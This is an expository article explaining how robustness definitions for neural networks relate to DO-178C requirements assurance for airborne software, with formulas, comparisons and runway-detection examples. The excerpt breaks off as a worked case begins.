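# What robustness testing of neural networks establishes for software requirements assurance

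## Assurance by requirements, and why neural networks do not fit it easily

Robustness testing checks whether a neural network's output stays the same when its input changes slightly. Requirements assurance is an older and broader practice in which engineers write checkable statements of what software must do, then record evidence that the software does it. Regulators of aircraft and other products whose failure can kill people approve software largely on this evidence. For neural networks, much of the available evidence concerns robustness.

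Robustness evidence can support one part of a requirement. Suppose a camera system must report whether a runway is in view. A robustness check considers one image, the reference input, and a set of altered versions of it, the perturbation set. If the check succeeds, the network gives the same answer on all of them. To conclude that the system meets its requirement on those images, an engineer must add that the answer on the original image was right and that the right answer is the same for every altered version. The second premise is false if some alterations hide the runway. A conclusion about actual flights also requires that the images checked represent the whole operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which the system must work. For some requirements, the output should not stay the same; an estimate of the distance to the runway, for example, should shrink as the aircraft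 approaches.

Civil aviation has the most explicit rules for requirements assurance, so the gap between the two kinds of evidence is easiest to see there.

### How DO-178C works

Airborne software normally goes through DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA wrote with its European counterpart EUROCAE. The first edition appeared in 1982, and the current one was finished in November 2011. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) summarises the European regulations as requiring avionic systems to safely perform their intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. DO-178C is not itself a regulation, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts it as a means of showing that software meets this requirement.

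The core of DO-178C is a list of objectives that the developer has to show are met. How many apply depends on the software level, which a separate safety assessment of the whole system sets from the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, level B for hazardous failures, level C for major ones and level D for minor ones. Level E software has no effect on safety and carries no objectives.

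Two layers of software requirements lie between the needs of the aircraft and the running program. Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* gives a practitioner's account of them. High-level requirements describe the software's intended behaviour at its boundary with the rest of the system. Low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write code directly from them. In an invented example, the high-level requirement is that the software shall warn the crew when usable fuel falls below 500 kg in flight. The low-level requirements then specify which sensors the program reads, how it averages their readings, and which comparison triggers the warning.

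For traceability, the developer records which low-level requirements carry out each high-level one, which code carries out each low-level requirement, and which tests exercise it. A reviewer can follow these links down from the requirements to check that the developer has not missed any, or up from any line of code to see why it is there.

All of this shows correctness, which is narrower than safety. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Holloway and Graydon (2018) set out to write down the argument that underlies DO-178C, since the standard itself gives only the objectives. They found that the step from "correct" to "safe" depends on the system's designers having already put everything that safety needs into the requirements. If the requirements are bad, following the standard may well produce software that faithfully implements them. They also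 found that the standard and its supporting documents seldom explain why a given set of objectives is enough. This makes it harder to justify replacing an old kind of evidence with a new one, because there is often no stated reason to judge the substitute against.

### Two separate testing objectives

DO-178C calls for normal-range test cases, which give the software valid inputs, and robustness test cases, which give it abnormal ones. For the fuel warning, normal-range cases would include readings of 501, 500 and 499 kg, and robustness cases might include a negative reading, a reading larger than the tanks can hold, and a sensor that has stopped sending data.

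Each type serves its own objective. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, list the standard's testing objectives with the levels at which each applies. The four that concern requirements are these ("executable object code" is the compiled program that runs on the aircraft):

| Objective | Levels |
|---|---|
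| Executable object code complies with high-level requirements | A, B, C, D |
| Executable object code is robust with high-level requirements | A, B, C, D |
| Executable object code complies with low-level requirements | A, B, C |
| Executable object code is robust with low-level requirements | A, B, C |

In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, too, compliance and robustness are separate premises, both necessary, although the evidence for both comes from the same three sets of records: the verification cases and procedures, the verification results, and the trace data.

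Neither type of test can replace the other. A fuel program that computes every valid reading correctly but crashes on a negative one meets the compliance objective and fails the robustness objective. A program that rejects every reading as invalid handles all the abnormal cases but never warns anyone about fuel. In both types of test, the tester compares the output with an expected result taken from a requirement, so somebody has already decided what the program must do when, for example, the sensor stops sending readings. Machine-learning researchers usually use "robustness" to mean that the output does not change, which is a different property.

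### Measuring whether the tests were enough

Passing the tests is weak evidence if the tests were few or badly chosen. DO-178C therefore requires two measurements of coverage. A reviewer first checks that tests exist for every requirement. A tool then records which parts of the code those tests ran (structural coverage). If those tests don't reach some of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the program contains a function that nobody asked for.

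The measure gets stricter with the level. At level C the tests must run every statement. Level B adds decision coverage, which requires every branching point to go each way at least once. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), under which the tests must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a warning comes on if fuel is below 500 kg *and* the aircraft is airborne. Decision coverage needs only two tests, such as one with both conditions true and one with both false. MC/DC needs three, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true. If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the three MC/DC tests would reveal the error, but the two decision coverage tests would not.

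Structural coverage is a substitute for an objective measure of software quality, as its advocates have acknowledged. In *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, written for the previous edition of the standard, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) write that the statistical methods used to assess the quality of physical devices do not carry over to software, and that nobody had found an objective test measure of software quality. They give this as part of the reason the industry relies on structural coverage. The substitute works for ordinary software because its behaviour depends on the branches of the code.

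### What a trained network computes

A neural network is a long calculation on numbers. For an image, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the inputs by its own numbers, called weights, adds up the results and one more number, the bias, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, often one that turns negative values into zero. A layer with input *x* therefore produces *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* holds the layer's weights, *b* its biases and *f* is the fixed function. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's output. In a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, the last layer gives one score per category, and the category with the highest score is the answer. According to Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, many current networks have thousands of these units in more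 than a hundred layers.

Engineers choose the number of layers and the form of *f*, but a training algorithm sets the weights. In supervised learning, the method most often proposed for safety-critical uses, the algorithm starts from some initial weights, runs the network on examples that people have already labelled with the right answers, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this until the network does well enough. The trained network's behaviour therefore comes from the examples and the training procedure.

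Neural networks are hard to assure by requirements because it is hard to say what their output should be, and why. Randomness is not the obstacle, because the proposals that aviation engineers take seriously freeze the weights before the network flies. The Air Current points out that a frozen network on suitable hardware may be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output.

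### Where the fit fails

Traceability is the first property lost with a neural network. In the fuel program, a reviewer can trace the comparison with 500 to a specific requirement, but no weight in a runway detector can be traced that way. The source code traces to a description of the arithmetic, but this is little help because the arithmetic would be the same for a network that recognises birds. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a presentation from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, concludes that neither the parts of the model nor the individual lines of code represent design choices that trace back to specific requirements.

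The low-level requirements are missing as well, and the training data takes their place. Vidot and colleagues argue that no text or conventional model can describe every way a runway may look through every sensor in all weather and light, so developers collect millions of images and rely on them to complete the requirement. While the low-level requirement "warn below 500 kg" fixes the right output for every possible reading, a labelled image fixes it only for that image and leaves open what should happen on the next frame of the same video. A wrong label also acts as a wrong requirement, and a reviewer is unlikely to find it among millions of labels.

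Dmitriev and colleagues propose a partial workaround. They treat training as a step before software development and use the trained network as the low-level requirements, much as engineers already generate code from design models. Coding then consists of implementing the stated arithmetic, which is routine. At levels A to C, however, the developer would have to show that those requirements are accurate, consistent and traceable, and nobody can review a table of weights for accuracy. The standard has no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, so the problem does not arise there, and the paper claims certifiability for that level only. Even at level D, the high-level requirements must be written in the ordinary way and be precise enough to test against.

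Storing the weights in a data file separate from the code does not help. DO-178C allows such files, such as configuration tables, but the developer must then verify all the behaviour that results from their contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for small, simple parameter sets but impossible for the weights of a large network.

Structural coverage fails in a different way: the developer can reach it, and it means almost nothing. The code of a network is mostly loops that multiply and add, and every input goes through the same loops. Where the fixed function contains a branch (negative or not), a single image sends some units one way and some the other. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one randomly picked input ran 100% of the code, and Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, likewise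 write that a single test case can reach full coverage. Since the weights play no part in which instructions run, a badly trained network would score about as well as a good one. Coverage has lost its power to reveal a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function. (Researchers have proposed coverage measures that count active neurons in place of lines of code, and these have problems of their own.)

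How much this matters depends on the network's task. Some networks replace an existing program to save memory or computing time. Goodloe's example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that warns of a possible collision and recommends a manoeuvre. Engineers know how to build such a system conventionally, so they can write exact requirements for the network version and test against them. Perception is harder because nobody can describe exactly, in terms of pixels, what a runway is or, in Goodloe's example, a hummingbird. Perception is also where engineers most want to use networks, because conventional programming offers no good alternative.

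### Why robustness drew attention

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could take an image that a neural network classified correctly and search for a very small change to the pixels that made the network misclassify it. The changes were often too small for a person to notice. Other networks, including some trained on different data, frequently misclassified the altered images too. These inputs came to be called adversarial examples.

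The finding is disturbing for anyone used to DO-178C. Every pixel in the altered image has a valid value, so the image is not an abnormal input like a dead sensor. It also runs the same code as the original, so structural coverage measures cannot distinguish them. Ordinary testing depends on generalizing from a few tested values, and the finding undermines this too. A tester of the fuel program tries 499 kg and perhaps 200 kg, then assumes that 350 kg will behave likewise because both the requirement and the code treat all values below 500 alike. With a network, a correct answer on one image does not justify assuming a correct answer on a nearly identical image.

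A robustness check tries to restore that licence in a small neighbourhood. Goodloe gives a common definition. A classifier *N* is locally robust at a reference input *x*₀, within distance *δ*, if

for every input *x* with ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ *δ*, *N*(*x*) = *N*(*x*₀).

The double bars stand for a measure of distance between inputs, such as the largest change to any one pixel. The formula is exact, it needs no description of a runway, and a program can search for violations or try to prove that there are none. Goodloe calls requirements refined to this degree "actionable specifications", and thinks that robustness has attracted so much attention partly because it is one of the few available for networks of this kind. Robustness is easy to state precisely, but that does not make it the property that the aircraft's requirements call for.

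Certification engineers also had better reasons to care about robustness. Regulations require correct function under all foreseeable conditions, and camera images in service are affected by noise, glare and dirt that no test set will reproduce exactly. Cofer lists large output changes after small input disturbances among the unintended behaviours that a developer has to rule out. Structural coverage used to help expose unintended behaviour. Vidot and colleagues consider adversarial robustness central to the certification process, but add that it only partly addresses the need to demonstrate the intended function.

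The definition supports the word "partially", because it compares the network's output on *x* with its output on *x*₀ and doesn't include the answer that the requirement calls for. A detector that reports "no runway" for a clear picture of a runway, and for every image within distance *δ* of it, is locally robust at that picture.

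## What robustness means in software standards and in machine learning

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA memorandum meant to inform the FAA, quotes the DO-178C definition of robustness for conventional software: the extent to which it can "continue to operate correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions". Applying this definition requires a requirement that specifies what "correctly" means. The machine-learning definition needs no such requirement, because a network is locally robust if its output stays the same on similar inputs. A detector that misses the runway in the same way on every similar picture is therefore locally robust, but not robust in the DO-178C sense.

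### Definitions in aviation documents

Documents on machine learning in aviation do not settle on either sense. Agogino and colleagues compared several and found that they use "robustness" for related but subtly different notions. One comes from *Final Report AFE 87* (2020) by AVSI, an aerospace research institute whose project members included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA. For networks that output a quantity, AVSI equates robustness with a limit on how much the output changes when the input changes. For classifiers, it means that the output stays constant near an example. Another document uses "stability" to mean much the same thing, that small variations in the input yield small variations in the output.

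Other documents include the requirement in their definitions. One defines robustness as the ability to maintain the level of performance under all foreseeable operating conditions, which Agogino and colleagues consider close to the conventional software definition. Another reserves "robustness" for adverse conditions, such as extreme or adversarial inputs, and defines "stability" as preserving the *intended* responses, within tolerances, when inputs change by a bounded amount. So one document defines "stability" by comparing the network with itself, and another by comparing it with its intended behaviour.

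The NASA memorandum proposes its own definition, under which a model is robust when its intended behaviour persists under bounded perturbation or variation of the input. For inputs from outside the operating domain, a response is robust if it does not violate the requirement on intended behaviour. Agogino and colleagues describe this definition as compatible with the ones they compared, but this overstates the agreement, since the detector that always misses the runway passes AVSI's test for classifiers and fails NASA's.

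### Formulas for one reference input

In the formulas below, *ε* is the largest distance allowed between the reference input *x*₀ and an altered version *x*. (Goodloe's definition used *δ* for this, but most of the literature keeps *δ* for changes in the output.) *N*(*x*) is the network's answer, *y* is the required answer, and *F*(*x*) is the numerical output that determines *N*(*x*). *F*(*x*) consists of a score or probability for each class in a classifier, or the output quantity, such as the distance to the runway, in a regression network.

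*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares all five definitions in this table except local robustness.

| Name | Condition for every *x* with ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ *ε* | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | *N*(*x*) = *N*(*x*₀) | The answer never changes |
| Classification robustness | *N*(*x*) = *y* | The answer is always the required one |
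| Strong classification robustness | *F*ᵧ(*x*) > *η* | The required answer always has a probability above *η* |
| Standard robustness | ‖*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*₀)‖ ≤ *δ* | The output numbers move by at most *δ* |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*₀)‖ ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x*₀‖ | The output moves at most *L* times as far as the input |

Local robustness and classification robustness are easy to confuse. In the introduction to *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that local robustness requires the network to predict every perturbed input correctly, but their formula compares the network only with its own answer on the reference input. Wurm (2024) distinguishes the two in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*. One condition specifies in advance which class the network must predict, while the other requires only that it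 predict the same class throughout.

Training a neural network involves making small adjustments that reduce an error, so the algorithm needs a slope to follow. Strong classification robustness provides one by setting a threshold, *η*, on the probability, whereas picking the class with the highest score does not. Casadio and colleagues cite a value of 0.52 for *η*.

Standard robustness is AVSI's definition for regression networks, and Lipschitz robustness is the special case in which the permitted output change is proportional to the input change. AVSI interprets the constant *L* as the worst-case gain, the most that the network can amplify a disturbance. A low gain is not always good, because a distance estimator with zero gain would report the same distance throughout the approach. Choosing the right value requires knowledge of the aircraft and its environment.

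### Which definition implies which

Classification robustness implies local robustness, because an answer that always equals *y* never changes. The reverse holds only if the network classifies *x*₀ correctly.

Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness when *η* is at least 0.5, because the class probabilities add up to 1, so no other class can score higher. With *η* = 0.4 the implication fails, because the required class could have a probability of 0.42 and a wrong one 0.50.

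A network that is Lipschitz robust with constant *L* also satisfies standard robustness with *δ* = *Lε*, but the converse is false. For example, an output that jumps by 0.05 immediately beside *x*₀ and then stays level satisfies standard robustness with *δ* = 0.05 but violates the Lipschitz condition for every *L*. Most real networks cannot jump like this. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention layers has some Lipschitz constant, but that its value is unknown after ordinary training and simple estimates tend to be far too high.

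In general, meeting a definition about labels does not imply meeting one about output numbers, or vice versa. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a blurry handwritten digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% probability. If a small change to the image lowers this to 49% and the answer flips to 9, the output has barely changed, so standard robustness with a reasonable *δ* holds but classification robustness fails. If the change instead raises the probability to 91%, the label stays the same but standard robustness fails. The two kinds of definition agree on images that the network classifies with high confidence.

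The connection is the margin, the gap between the winning score and the runner-up. If a network's scores have a known Lipschitz constant *L* over the whole input space, Brau and colleagues show that its answer cannot change within the radius

margin ÷ (*L* × √2),

when both distances are ordinary straight-line distances. With scores of 3 for "runway" and 1 for "no runway", and *L* = 4, the radius is 2 ÷ 5.66, or about 0.35. The theorem turns a statement about numbers into one about labels, but the label it protects is whatever the network said.

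How much the choice of definition matters shows in an experiment by Casadio and colleagues. They trained small networks on greyscale pictures of clothing and of German traffic signs, then had a verifier, Marabou, check 200 test images from each set with *ε* = 0.1. These are the results for the networks that they had trained towards Lipschitz robustness:

| Definition checked | Clothing images that passed | Traffic signs that passed |
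|---|---|---|
| Standard robustness (*δ* = 10) | 100% | 97% |
| Classification robustness | 34% | 4.5% |
| Lipschitz robustness (*L* = 10) | 0% | 0% |

All the scores in a column come from the same network, images and perturbation set. The high scores for standard robustness are probably partly due to a loose tolerance, since the outputs ranged from −100 to 100 and a change of 10 counted as small.

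Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding both forms of classification robustness where possible, because they can require contradictory answers. If a picture labelled 7 and a picture labelled 9 are less than 2*ε* apart, some images are within *ε* of both, and the definition requires two different answers for them. The advice has a drawback for assurance, because standard robustness doesn't specify the required answer. They also concede that *L* is hard to interpret for images, since it is unclear what it means for class probabilities to change at most twice as far as pixels. *L* is easier to interpret for a controller, where it can relate, say, a change in measured distance to a change in commanded acceleration.

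### Robustness over the whole input space

All five definitions concern one reference input. No useful classifier could satisfy a definition that required *N*(*x*) = *N*(*x*′) for every pair of inputs within *ε* of each other. A runway classifier has to change its answer somewhere between a picture with a runway and a picture without one, and two images on either side of that decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. AVSI concludes that only a classifier that gives every input the same output could be robust everywhere.

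Researchers have repaired the definition in several ways. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) applies the condition only to inputs where the top score leads by at least a stated margin, and *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) likewise exempts low-confidence inputs. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an extra answer, "cannot certify", for inputs near a boundary. A network could pass by always giving that answer, so the definition is useful only alongside a measure of accuracy. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) uses a generative model, a program that turns random numbers into realistic images, and perturbs those numbers instead of the pixels. Its definition requires that, with probability at least 1 − *δ* over the random numbers drawn, the classifier is right on every image generated from numbers within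 *ε* of those drawn.

Regression networks do not face this obstacle, because their outputs can change gradually. Fukuda and colleagues define global robustness for one output *F*ₖ over a region *Ω* of inputs:

for all *x*, *x*′ in *Ω* with ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ *ε*, |*F*ₖ(*x*) − *F*ₖ(*x*′)| ≤ *δ*.

This form of global robustness lets both inputs vary, whereas local robustness fixes one of them. In adaptive cruise control, for example, similar traffic situations should never produce drastically different commands. The global property implies standard robustness, for the output it covers, at every reference input whose perturbation set lies inside *Ω*. Passing a local check at ten thousand reference inputs does not imply the global property.

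### What counts as a small change

Every formula so far contains a distance, and a different distance gives a different perturbation set. Two are common. The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 distance squares the change at each pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root. In a grey picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), they rank the same alterations very differently:

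| Alteration | L-infinity distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| One white pixel turns black | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel changes by 0.02, up or down | 0.02 | 20 |
| A black patch of 20 × 20 pixels turns white | 1 | 20 |
| The whole picture brightens by 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 |

A single dead pixel is the largest possible change in L-infinity distance but a negligible one in L2 distance. An L2 radius of 20 includes faint changes to every pixel, but it also includes a white patch that could cover a distant runway, which might change the required answer.

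Other perturbation sets imitate the effects of a physical cause. For brightness and contrast, each altered image is *x* = *a* × *x*₀ + *b*, where *a* scales the contrast, *b* shifts the brightness, and values outside the range 0 to 1 are clipped to it. A check might cover *a* from 0.8 to 1.2 and *b* from −0.1 to 0.1. Only two numbers vary, compared with a million in the distance-based sets, so this set allows far fewer kinds of change, even though its images can differ more from the original.

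Rotation varies a single number, the angle. When a picture turns by one degree, a point 500 pixels from the centre moves by almost nine pixels. At the border between a white edge line and dark asphalt, this shift turns white pixels dark, so the L-infinity distance between the two pictures is close to its maximum, although a person would hardly notice the difference.

Sensor noise adds a small random amount to each pixel. Engineers usually describe it with a probability distribution, and the commonly used normal distribution sets no limit on how large the noise can be. AVSI separates this minor noise from the large changes caused by a degraded or failed sensor, and from inputs that look new because the developers' data did not represent some operating condition. The set of images within a given distance of a good image may include neither of these last two kinds of input.

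### Worst case and typical case

Adversarial robustness is a statement about the worst case: no image in the perturbation set changes the answer. Corruption robustness concerns typical changes such as noise, blur or fog, and the natural measure for it is a probability. If *x* is a randomly corrupted version of *x*₀, the condition is

P(*N*(*x*) = *N*(*x*₀)) ≥ 1 − *p*,

where *p* is the tolerated share of changed answers. One bad image among billions breaks adversarial robustness and barely affects the probability.

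Brau and colleagues observe that adversarial perturbations take fairly little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. Casadio and colleagues also rarely found violations by chance. When they drew random images from the perturbation sets, 100% satisfied standard robustness and more than 98% satisfied strong classification robustness. Yet on much smaller versions of such networks, with 30 units in the first layer instead of 100, the Marabou verifier confirmed classification robustness for at most 34% of the images.

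A worst-case result covers typical changes only if those changes stay inside the set. Suppose the noise at each pixel is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01. About 46,000 pixels in the million-pixel picture will then change by more than 0.02, so a proof for an L-infinity radius of 0.02 does not cover this ordinary noise. The same noise has an L2 size of about 10, so a proof for an L2 radius of 20 would cover it.

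AVSI argues that the source of a variation is largely irrelevant, since a system that reacts violently to small changes is unsafe whether an attacker or the weather causes them. This is sound for worst-case guarantees, but an estimate of how often a system will fail depends on the source, because an attacker looks for bad inputs that the weather would rarely produce.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read Article 15 of the Act as also separating problems by source, with unintended errors and faults under "robustness" and deliberate manipulation under "cybersecurity". On that reading, most published machine-learning research on adversarial robustness falls under the Act's cybersecurity requirement. The Act does not define robustness, and Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) write in *Lost in Vagueness* that the methods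 for assessing it are also underspecified.

### Accuracy, generalisation and reliability

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the network gives the required answer. A program that always reports "no runway" is locally robust at every image, but it is wrong on every image that contains a runway. High accuracy with little robustness is also common. Casadio and colleagues' ordinarily trained clothing classifier was right on 88.2% of test images, but Marabou confirmed classification robustness for only 1.5% in a smaller version of the classifier.

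Brau and colleagues combine the two properties in *robust accuracy*, the probability that a randomly drawn input is both correctly classified and locally robust at radius *ε*. At *ε* = 0 this is plain accuracy. They combine them because a robustness certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can be wrong with high confidence throughout the neighbourhood.

In the NASA memorandum, generalisation is a network's ability to perform as required on inputs from the operating domain that it did not receive during development. Developers estimate it by comparing the network's average performance on training data and on separate test data from the same distribution. A network can do well on this comparison and still have an adversarial example close to nearly every test image, because the test set does not contain those examples. Agogino and colleagues treat robustness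 as an extension of generalisation to inputs whose distribution may have shifted, for instance because the weather or time of day differs from that in the training data.

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions, so it depends on the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs. A detector that fails only on an image that occurs once in ten million flights may be reliable enough without being robust on that image. If a detector misses snow-covered runways, it is unreliable at a northern airport in winter, even if its output is stable under small changes to every test image. Brau and colleagues write that a safety-critical system is only as reliable as the measurement of its robustness, but this claim omits the operational profile and errors on unaltered inputs.

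### One runway photograph in haze

A clear photograph of a runway might have dark asphalt with a brightness of 0.2 and white markings with a brightness of 0.9. Haze replaces part of each pixel's light with a uniform grey of 0.8. When it replaces 30%, the asphalt rises to 0.38 and the markings fall to 0.87, so the L-infinity distance from the clear photograph is 0.18. The perturbation set in this example contains the photograph with every amount of haze from none to 30%. A hypothetical detector A gives "runway" a probability of 0.90 on the clear photograph, falling steadily to 0.51 at 30% haze, while a hypothetical detector B gives it 0.05 throughout.

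| Definition | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | Robust | Robust |
| Classification robustness, required answer "runway" | Robust | Not robust |
| Strong classification robustness, *η* = 0.52 | Not robust | Not robust |
| Standard robustness, *δ* = 0.1 | Not robust | Robust |
| Lipschitz robustness, *L* = 3 | Robust | Robust |
| NASA's definition, if the intended behaviour is to report the runway | Robust | Not robust |

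By the standard definition, the detector that never detects the runway is more robust than A. A's classifications are also fragile if the perturbation set expands from these hazy versions to every image within an L-infinity distance of 0.18. The larger set includes countless patterns that no haze would produce, and A has almost no margin against them because its output probability in the thickest haze is only 0.51.

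Under DO-178C, whether A and B pass depends on the wording of the requirement. If the system must report the runway in haze of this thickness, only A behaves correctly. If it must instead declare the image unusable, both fail, A because it kept the same answer. If haze is an ordinary condition within the operating domain, the hazy photograph is a valid input, so a test with it is a normal-range case and counts towards compliance. A robustness case for the same detector would be, for example, a camera that keeps sending the same frame.

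## The argument from robustness to satisfied requirements

An engineer needs seven premises to conclude from robustness results that a network meets its requirement. The example beside each premise concerns a network that classifies images taken from a taxiing aircraft. The network must output "blocked" if a vehicle is on the taxiway ahead and "clear" otherwise.

1. *The requirement is a relation between inputs and acceptable outputs over a stated domain.* For every picture that the camera could take at the listed airports, in the listed weather, the requirement settles which answer is acceptable.
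2. *The output is acceptable at each reference input.* The network answers correctly on the unaltered test pictures.
3. *The required answer is the same throughout each perturbation set.* No alteration in the set hides a vehicle or creates the image of one.
4. *The network's output is the same throughout each perturbation set.* This is local robustness.
5. *The perturbation sets cover the domain, or sample it well enough to bound the failure rate.* Either every possible picture lies in some set, or the test pictures support an estimate for the rest.
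6. *The network that the engineers analysed behaves like the one installed.* Conversion to the aircraft's hardware has not changed its answers.
7. *A component that meets its requirement is enough for the system.* If the answers are right, the aircraft stops in time.

Robustness tests and proofs are evidence for premise 4. The other six premises need their own evidence. They are easy to overlook because robustness results are typically stated without reference to the requirement or the aircraft.

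### What follows from premises 2 to 4

Let *y*(*x*) be the answer that the requirement calls for on input *x*. For a reference input *x*₀ and any altered version *x* in its perturbation set,

*N*(*x*) = *N*(*x*₀) = *y*(*x*₀) = *y*(*x*).

The first equality is premise 4, the second is premise 2 and the third is premise 3. The network's answer on *x* is therefore the required one. The same reasoning works at every reference input where all three premises hold, so it establishes the requirement for every input that lies in at least one of their perturbation sets, but establishes nothing about inputs outside all of them.

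Classification robustness, the condition that *N*(*x*) = *y* throughout the set, merges premises 2 and 4. It also assumes premise 3, since it uses a single *y* as the required answer for every altered version. A verifier that proves the formula for *y* = "clear" shows that the network answers "clear" for every picture in the set, but not that this answer is always correct, which depends on the taxiways shown.

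All three premises must hold at the same reference inputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network is right on 9,700 of 10,000 test pictures and locally robust at 8,000. Between 7,700 and 8,000 pictures then support the conclusion, depending on how many of the 300 errors are among the robust pictures. The two percentages alone don't determine the exact number. The robust accuracy that Brau and colleagues define directly counts the pictures where the network is both right and robust.

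If a requirement accepts several outputs, premise 3 can be weaker. The acceptable outputs may differ between inputs in the set, as long as they always include the network's output at the reference input.

### The same argument for a numerical output

For a network that estimates an angle, exact equality is too much to ask, and the argument has to add up errors. Let *T*(*x*) be the true angle and *F*(*x*) the network's estimate. The triangle inequality (the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour) gives

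|*F*(*x*) − *T*(*x*)| ≤ |*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*₀)| + |*F*(*x*₀) − *T*(*x*₀)| + |*T*(*x*₀) − *T*(*x*)|.

The terms on the right are the change in the network's output, its error at the reference input, and the change in the true angle, which correspond to premises 4, 2 and 3. With invented values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 degrees for these terms, the error on any altered picture is at most 0.8 degrees. The error reaches this bound if, for example, the true angle is 2.0 degrees and the estimate 2.3 on the reference picture, and the true angle is 1.9 and the estimate 2.7 on an altered picture.

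On this perturbation set, the argument succeeds if the requirement allows an error of 1 degree but fails if it allows only 0.5. The network may still meet the stricter requirement, because the bound assumes that all three parts add up in the same direction.

A robustness check measures only the first of the three terms. A network whose output never changed could still be wrong by 0.4 degrees. If the true angle changes a lot, a steady output guarantees a large error. Suppose the set also contains pictures in which the aircraft has turned by 2 degrees. With the same 0.3 and 0.4, the error on those pictures is at least 2 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 1.3 degrees. A network that gave the exact angle for those pictures would fail the robustness check.

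### Two counterexamples

A network that answers "clear" for every picture is perfectly robust but useless, like the program that always reports "no runway". Premise 2 is false on each test picture that contains a vehicle, so checking the network's answers on the unaltered pictures exposes the fault if the test set has enough pictures with vehicles. If one picture in 1,000 shows a vehicle, the network's accuracy and robust accuracy are both 99.9%, because its answer is right and stable on the other 999. The developer therefore has to check premise 2 separately on the pictures for which "blocked" is the required answer.

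The other counterexample is a rule to alert when an obstacle is less than 500 m away and to stay silent otherwise. With a reference input of 499 m and perturbations of up to 5 m either way, the perturbation set runs from 494 m to 504 m. The rule requires an alert at 499 m and silence at 502 m. A network that is robust at 499 m gives the same output at both distances, so it breaks the rule at one of them. Premise 3 is false here, and the network can meet its requirement only if premise 4 is also false.

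The same conflict arises at every reference distance from 495 m to 505 m. A perfect network, tested at distances spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 m, would fail about 1% of its robustness checks. Retraining it until it passed every check would introduce errors.

Relaxing the rule helps only partly. Suppose the network must alert below 495 m, must stay silent above 505 m, and may do either in between. A steady alert is now acceptable everywhere from 494 m to 504 m. But the network still has to switch from alert to silence at some distance, and near that distance it fails the robustness check even though it satisfies the relaxed rule. The premises are therefore sufficient but not necessary for the conclusion, and a failed robustness check does not by itself show that a network violates its requirement.

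### Are the reference answers right?

To check premise 2, the tester runs the network on each reference input and compares the output with the label. This comparison involves no extrapolation, but it is reliable only if the label is correct.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, cite a study in which the same model's errors fell by 30% when three retinal specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. Labels also need a definition. If a network must place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position, somebody has to decide which part of the pedestrian marks that position, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest the part closest to the road.

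Premise 2 concerns individual inputs, but test results are usually averages. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) argue that no single statistic fully describes the performance of a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. They suggest adding limits for particular situations, such as a limit on the share of aircraft missed at very close range. Some errors are also worse than others. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than reading it as 70 mph. A requirement could accept the first error and forbid the second, but a plain accuracy score counts both the same.

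Correct answers on training images are weak evidence of correct answers elsewhere in the domain, so Gariel and colleagues want the images used for certification to come at least from separate flights, and preferably from an independent party.

### A worked case: steering along the runway

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, set out an assurance argument for a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. They wrote the paper at GE for the FAA, which sponsored the work but has not adopted it as policy. A failure could be catastrophic, so they assume the system is level A.

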